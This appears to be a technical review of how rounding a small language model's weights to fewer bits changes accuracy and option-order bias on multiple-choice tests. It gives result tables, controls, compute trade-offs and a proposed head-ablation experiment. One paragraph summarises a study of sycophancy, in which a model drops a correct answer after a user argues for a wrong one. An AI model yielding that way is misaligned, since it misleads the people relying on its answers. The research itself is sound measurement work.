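Round-to-nearest is the simplest way to quantise a model. It divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale $s$. At $b$ bits, it replaces each weight $w$ with a whole number $q$, and the model then uses $s \times q$ in place of $w$:

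$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

At 4 bits, the denominator is 7, so the weight with the largest absolute value in the group becomes 7 or −7 and the others become whole numbers in that range. The table shows the values a model would use for a made-up group of four weights.

| Bits | Scale | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
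| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.700 | −0.309 | 0.121 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.0226 | 0.700 | −0.316 | 0.113 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.1000 | 0.700 | −0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2333 | 0.700 | −0.233 | 0.233 | 0 |

At 8 bits, every weight stays within 0.002 of its original value. At 4 bits, the smallest weight rounds to zero, and at 3 bits, the third weight nearly doubles.

One large weight can also cause smaller weights that share its scale to be rounded to 0. If the first weight were 2.1 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 0.3, and the last two weights would both become 0.

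Other methods try to reduce the error that rounding causes. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to compensate. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply large activations, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

### Two small models at five precisions

Khan and colleagues measured how quantisation affects sensitivity to option order. They searched paper titles and found no earlier study that combined the two, though one that uses different terms may exist.

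The experiment used round-to-nearest copies of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 weights per group. These copies had rounded attention and MLP weights but kept the token vectors, output matrix and activations at 16 bits. The 1,200 questions came in equal numbers from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Each model answered every question with the options in eight different orders, and the letter with the highest logit counted as its answer.

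| Model | Bits | Accuracy, one order (%) | Accuracy, four orders averaged (%) | Flip rate | Slot skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 49.4 | 54.8 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.6B | 8 | 48.7 | 55.0 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.6B | 6 | 51.2 | 55.9 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 35.1 | 47.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.6B | 3 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1.7B | 8 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
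| 1.7B | 6 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 61.8 | 66.8 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.7B | 3 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Rounding to 8 or 6 bits made little difference. The 6-bit copies were 1.8 and 0.9 points more accurate than the originals. Khan and colleagues couldn't explain this and don't claim that rounding improves a model. Averaging, which cancels a fixed slot preference, reduced the gains to 1.1 and 0.8 points, so part of the improvement may come from rounding that happened to weaken the preference.

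Going from 16 bits to 4, the smaller model lost 14.3 points of accuracy and its slot skew more than tripled. The larger model lost 5.6 points, and its skew rose much less. The most-chosen slot also changed in both models. The smaller model put 40% of its answers in slot D at 16 bits and 78% in slot A at 4 bits. The larger one went from a slight preference for A (29%) to a stronger one for B (37%).

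This is a problem for remedies like PriDe, which estimate a model's preference once and then divide it out. An estimate made on the smaller model at 16 bits would steer answers away from D, but the 4-bit copy is biased towards A.

On the power-failure question from the beginning, the 4-bit copy chose slot A in all four cyclic orders. When Khan and colleagues averaged its probabilities over those orders, the right answer, the flashlights, got 0.38 and the next option 0.24, so the copy had kept some information about the right answer. Their rule for picking the example required the average to be right, so the example shows averaging at its best. Over all the questions, averaging recovered most of the accuracy that the smaller model had lost at 4 bits, but the 16-bit model also improved with averaging and stayed 7 points ahead.

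The 4-bit copy's accuracy also depends heavily on where a test puts the correct answers. For the smaller model, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the correct option was 28 points at 16 bits and 76 points at 4 bits. For the larger model, it grew from 17 points to 27. If a test usually lists the correct option first, the smaller model's 4-bit copy could look much better than it is.

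### Whether rounding itself causes the skew

A less accurate model will probably flip more often even if it hasn't become more sensitive to order. To allow for this, Khan and colleagues used the simple model of damage described earlier, which replaces some of the 16-bit answers with random ones until their accuracy matches the 4-bit copy's.

For the smaller model, this means replacing 59% of the answers, which gives an expected flip rate of 0.69. The actual rate was 0.64. For the larger model, the expected rate was 0.39 and the actual rate was 0.34. Random replacement didn't account for the slot skew. Random answers spread evenly over the slots, so the expected skew was only 0.06 for both models, but the actual skew was 0.53 for the smaller model and 0.12 for the larger one.

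The flip rates are weak evidence that order sensitivity didn't increase. Khan and colleagues compare one order from the original cyclic set with one from the reversed set, and in a quarter of these pairs the same option is in slot A. A model that always picks A therefore gets a flip rate of 0.75, the same rate that random guessing would give.

Suppose the smaller model's 4-bit copy always answered A on 59% of the questions and was unchanged on the rest. Its accuracy would fall to the same 35% and its skew would rise to about 0.4, but its flip rate would be only 0.61. Positional bias can therefore increase a lot even when the flip rate is below the expected value. The same-slot share, the proportion of pairs within a cyclic set in which the model picks the same slot, shows the change more clearly. It rose from 0.24 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

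Khan and colleagues tested whether rounding itself causes the extra skew or whether any equally large change to the weights would produce it. They measured the typical rounding error in each group of weights, then added random noise of that strength to the original weights instead of rounding them.

| Copy | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate | Slot skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, rounded to 4 bits | 35.1 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
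| 0.6B, first noise draw | 38.6 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 0.6B, second noise draw | 33.4 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 1.7B, rounded to 4 bits | 61.8 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.7B, noise | 50.0 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Khan and colleagues call the noise control inconclusive, and that seems right. With the smaller model, rounding produced more skew than either noise draw, but the two draws differ too much to show what range is normal. With the larger model, noise did more harm than rounding on every measure.

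Rounding could still have an effect that noise does not. It set 16% of the weights to exactly zero, and its errors depend on the weights, whereas the noise was independent of them. But the result of rounding also depends on arbitrary choices such as group size. In a pilot on ARC-Easy, the smaller model's 4-bit skew was 0.27 with groups of 32 weights, 0.39 with groups of 64 and 0.23 with groups of 128, compared with 0.16 at 16 bits. Testing twenty or more noise draws and several group sizes would show whether the effects of rounding and noise differ.

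### Which questions are sensitive to order

Khan and colleagues calculated a flip rate for each question at each precision to test whether the same questions stay sensitive to order. If they did, a user could identify them at 16 bits and average over orders only for those. The rank correlation between flip rates at 16 and 8 bits was 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.97 for the larger. Between 16 and 4 bits, it was 0.20 and 0.64. The correlation between the two noisy copies of the smaller model was only 0.15, so each damaged copy seems to be sensitive to order on its own set of questions.

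A model's answer can depend on option order at 4 bits even when the model was confident at 16 bits. On the questions where the 16-bit models had the widest gap between their top two options, reordering the options changed the answer in at most 2% of pairs. On the same questions, the 4-bit copies changed their answer in 51% of pairs for the smaller model and 17% for the larger.

The 4-bit copy's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The smaller model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.68 at both precisions, even though its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. At 4 bits, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one only 56% of the time. Agreement between orders, measured as the share of the four orders in which the model's answer matched the averaged answer, was more useful. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones 65% of the time and doesn't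 require an answer key.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found no substantial difference in confidence or calibration between 16-bit models and their 4-bit and 8-bit versions. It used different models and quantisers, so the overconfidence may be specific to small models that rounding has badly damaged.

### More bits or more orders

Someone with a fixed amount of compute can use it for higher precision or for asking the question in more orders. Khan and colleagues compare the two by how much weight data the model has to read. A pass at $b$ bits reads $(b+0.25)/16$ as much as a 16-bit pass, where the 0.25 covers the scale that each group of 64 weights shares.

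| Bits | Orders averaged | Cost in 16-bit passes | 0.6B accuracy (%) | 1.7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.27 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.53 | 40.4 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.03 | 52.4 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8 | 66.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9 | 72.0 |

Both models were more accurate with two orders at 6 bits than with one at 16 bits. With four orders at 4 bits, they were about as accurate as with one at 16 bits and gave steadier answers, with flip rates of 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.42 and 0.28. But they did worse than with two orders at 6 bits, which took less compute. Khan and colleagues recommend 6-bit weights and as many orders as the compute budget allows, up to four, or a single 4-bit pass if the budget is too small for one 6-bit pass.

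The savings are probably smaller than those in the table. The formula treats every weight as quantised, but the token vectors and output matrix stayed at 16 bits, and they hold 26% of the smaller model's weights and 18% of the larger one's. If each pass reads them in full, a 6-bit pass reads 0.55 times as much data as a 16-bit pass in the smaller model and 0.50 times as much in the larger, so running two orders at 6 bits reads about as much data as running one at 16 bits.

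Software that processes several orders together can read the weights just once, so each extra order takes much less time. Khan and colleagues didn't report running times or test 5-bit weights, which could be a better choice for small budgets.

### Other quantisers and larger models

It isn't clear how far these results apply to the models most people use. GPTQ and AWQ usually degrade a model less than round-to-nearest does at 3 and 4 bits, and both Qwen models are very small. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B was by far the most biased of eight models even before quantisation.

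Kurtskhalia (2026), in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, tested AWQ on larger models from the same family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 96 requests for car recommendations, 20 times per request at each precision. At 4 bits, the chance that two answers to the same request named the same brand rose by 5.1 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model. In the most extreme case, the 16-bit model recommended Tesla 13 times out of 20 and the 4-bit copy all 20 times. The typical request showed no change, and neither larger model narrowed its recommendations significantly.

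These prompts didn't list any options, so there was no option order to vary. They still show that a better quantiser can push an 8-billion-parameter model towards a default answer. In a multiple-choice test, that default might be a particular option position.

The position of an instruction can also affect whether a model keeps its answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then argued for a wrong option. In a check on Qwen3-4B, an instruction to reply with only a letter appeared either in the original question or in the user's objection. The model gave in less often when the instruction was in the question, by 7.8 points at 4 bits and 11.1 points at full precision.

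Quantisation therefore doesn't seem to cause this effect. But the test had only 36 questions, so the 3.3-point difference between the two results is about one question. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues also give two p-values for the 4-bit result, 0.10 and 0.017, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The check also concerns the position of an instruction in a conversation rather than the order of options in a list, so it can't confirm or contradict Khan and colleagues' results.

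Future studies should compare individual answers as well as totals. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised copies on tests of demographic bias. In one test, even when the overall score didn't change significantly, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, because switches in opposite directions cancelled out. Slot skew is also a total, so a 4-bit copy could have the same skew as the original and still answer many questions differently.

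The bit count on a model's label can also be misleading. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured the files of several quantised models and found that a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 5.2 bits per weight, because some parts of the network stay at higher precision. Two models with the same label may therefore have been rounded by very different amounts.

### The key-value cache and long contexts

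A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This key-value cache takes up a lot of memory in a long context, so some software quantises it too. Khan and colleagues left it at 16 bits.

Errors in the cache do the most harm at the tokens that receive the most attention. Ding, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *HyQuant* that 1% of positions received 47% of the attention in Qwen3-8B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. They rounded the cache to 4 bits and measured the output error of one of Qwen3-8B's late attention layers. Keeping the most-attended 1% or 5% of positions at full precision reduced the error to nearly that of an 8-bit cache, for inputs of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their method keeps the top 5% and a window of recent tokens at full precision, and rounds the rest to 4 bits.

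A mixed-precision cache could introduce its own positional bias. Text in the recent window keeps full precision however little attention it receives, but a document in the middle loses precision unless it receives enough attention early on. Ding and colleagues report nearly unchanged scores on LongBench and two sets of mathematics problems, but these tests don't vary the position of the evidence. One could check for this bias by moving the answer through a list of 20 documents, as Liu and colleagues did in 2023, with the cache at 16 bits, entirely at 4 bits, and at mixed precision.

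RoPE may also make some models harder to quantise. A few coordinates of the queries and keys are far larger than the rest. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) traces them to RoPE and finds them as early as the first layers. They matter a great deal for using information in the prompt, but much less for recalling facts from training. The paper compares three quantisation methods and reports that those designed to handle the large values better preserve the model's ability to use its context.

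The formula for the scale suggests why. If the largest magnitude in a group of key coordinates is 20, the group's shared 4-bit scale is 20/7, or about 2.9, and every coordinate with a magnitude below about 1.4 becomes 0. Since the large values come from RoPE, damage to them might affect evidence at some distances more than others. However, the paper's result is about the use of context in general and doesn't establish a link with positional bias.

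### Whether located heads and channels survive

An edit to the heads that carry a bias in a 16-bit model will also run on a 4-bit copy, because quantisation doesn't renumber the heads, but those heads may no longer have the same effect. There appears to be no published test of this for positional bias. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes work applying interpretability tools to quantised models in general as still preliminary.

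Research on other behaviour gives some reason for concern that quantisation may change a model's internal components even when its performance holds up. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. At 6 bits, the model became slightly better at predicting text, yet only 51.3% of its active features survived. Features with high peak activations survived reliably, while weak ones were the most vulnerable. Khan and colleagues' 6-bit copies also performed as well as the originals, but this doesn't show that they used the same components.

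*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* found that in smaller models, quantisation increased the number of neurons with a large influence on the output, while in larger models it reduced that number. These counts can't show whether the same neurons are influential before and after quantisation.

The evidence from attention heads is more encouraging. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) located heads that help a model retrieve information, then kept them at 8 bits when it quantised the activations. This generally had a larger effect than protecting the same number of random heads, although both effects were small. The result suggests that located heads can still matter in a quantised model, but these heads were chosen for their role in retrieval, not positional bias.

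An edit may need new settings after quantisation, even if the same heads carry the bias. Khan and colleagues' smaller model favoured option D at 16 bits and option A at 4 bits, so a steering vector that countered the preference for D could leave the preference for A unchanged or strengthen it.

Some quantisers rotate the residual stream before rounding, which mixes its coordinates. This would spread the position channel that Yu and colleagues found in Mistral-7B over many coordinates, so an edit to that channel would have to undo the rotation first.

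An experiment to settle the question for heads could go as follows:

1. Quantise several models, from about 1 billion parameters to at least 14 billion, with round-to-nearest at 8, 6 and 4 bits and with GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits. Also make 20 noisy copies of each model, with noise as strong as the 4-bit rounding error.
2. In the 16-bit model and in every copy, find the heads whose removal most reduces the positional part of the logit difference. Repeat the search in the 16-bit model with different questions to see how much the list varies by chance.
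3. On new questions, remove the heads found at 16 bits from each copy. In separate runs, remove the heads found in the copy itself, and random heads from the same layers.
4. Record the positional part, the preference between the options, the flip rate, the slot skew and the accuracy each time.

| Result in the 4-bit copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing the 16-bit heads works as well as removing the copy's own | The same heads still carry the bias |
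| Only removing the copy's own heads works | Other heads now carry the bias |
| Neither works better than removing random heads | The bias is spread over many heads or lies outside them |

If the noisy copies give the same result as the rounded ones, the change is due to damage in general. If only the rounded copies rely on different heads, the change is specific to rounding.

Activation patching could then test how rounding changes the bias. The quantised copy has the same heads as the original, with outputs of the same size, so an investigator can run a question through both models and replace one head's output in the 4-bit copy with the same head's output from the 16-bit original. If this returns the positional part to its 16-bit value, rounding has changed the bias at least partly through that head. The investigator would again need to run the question in both orders to separate the positional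 part from the preference.
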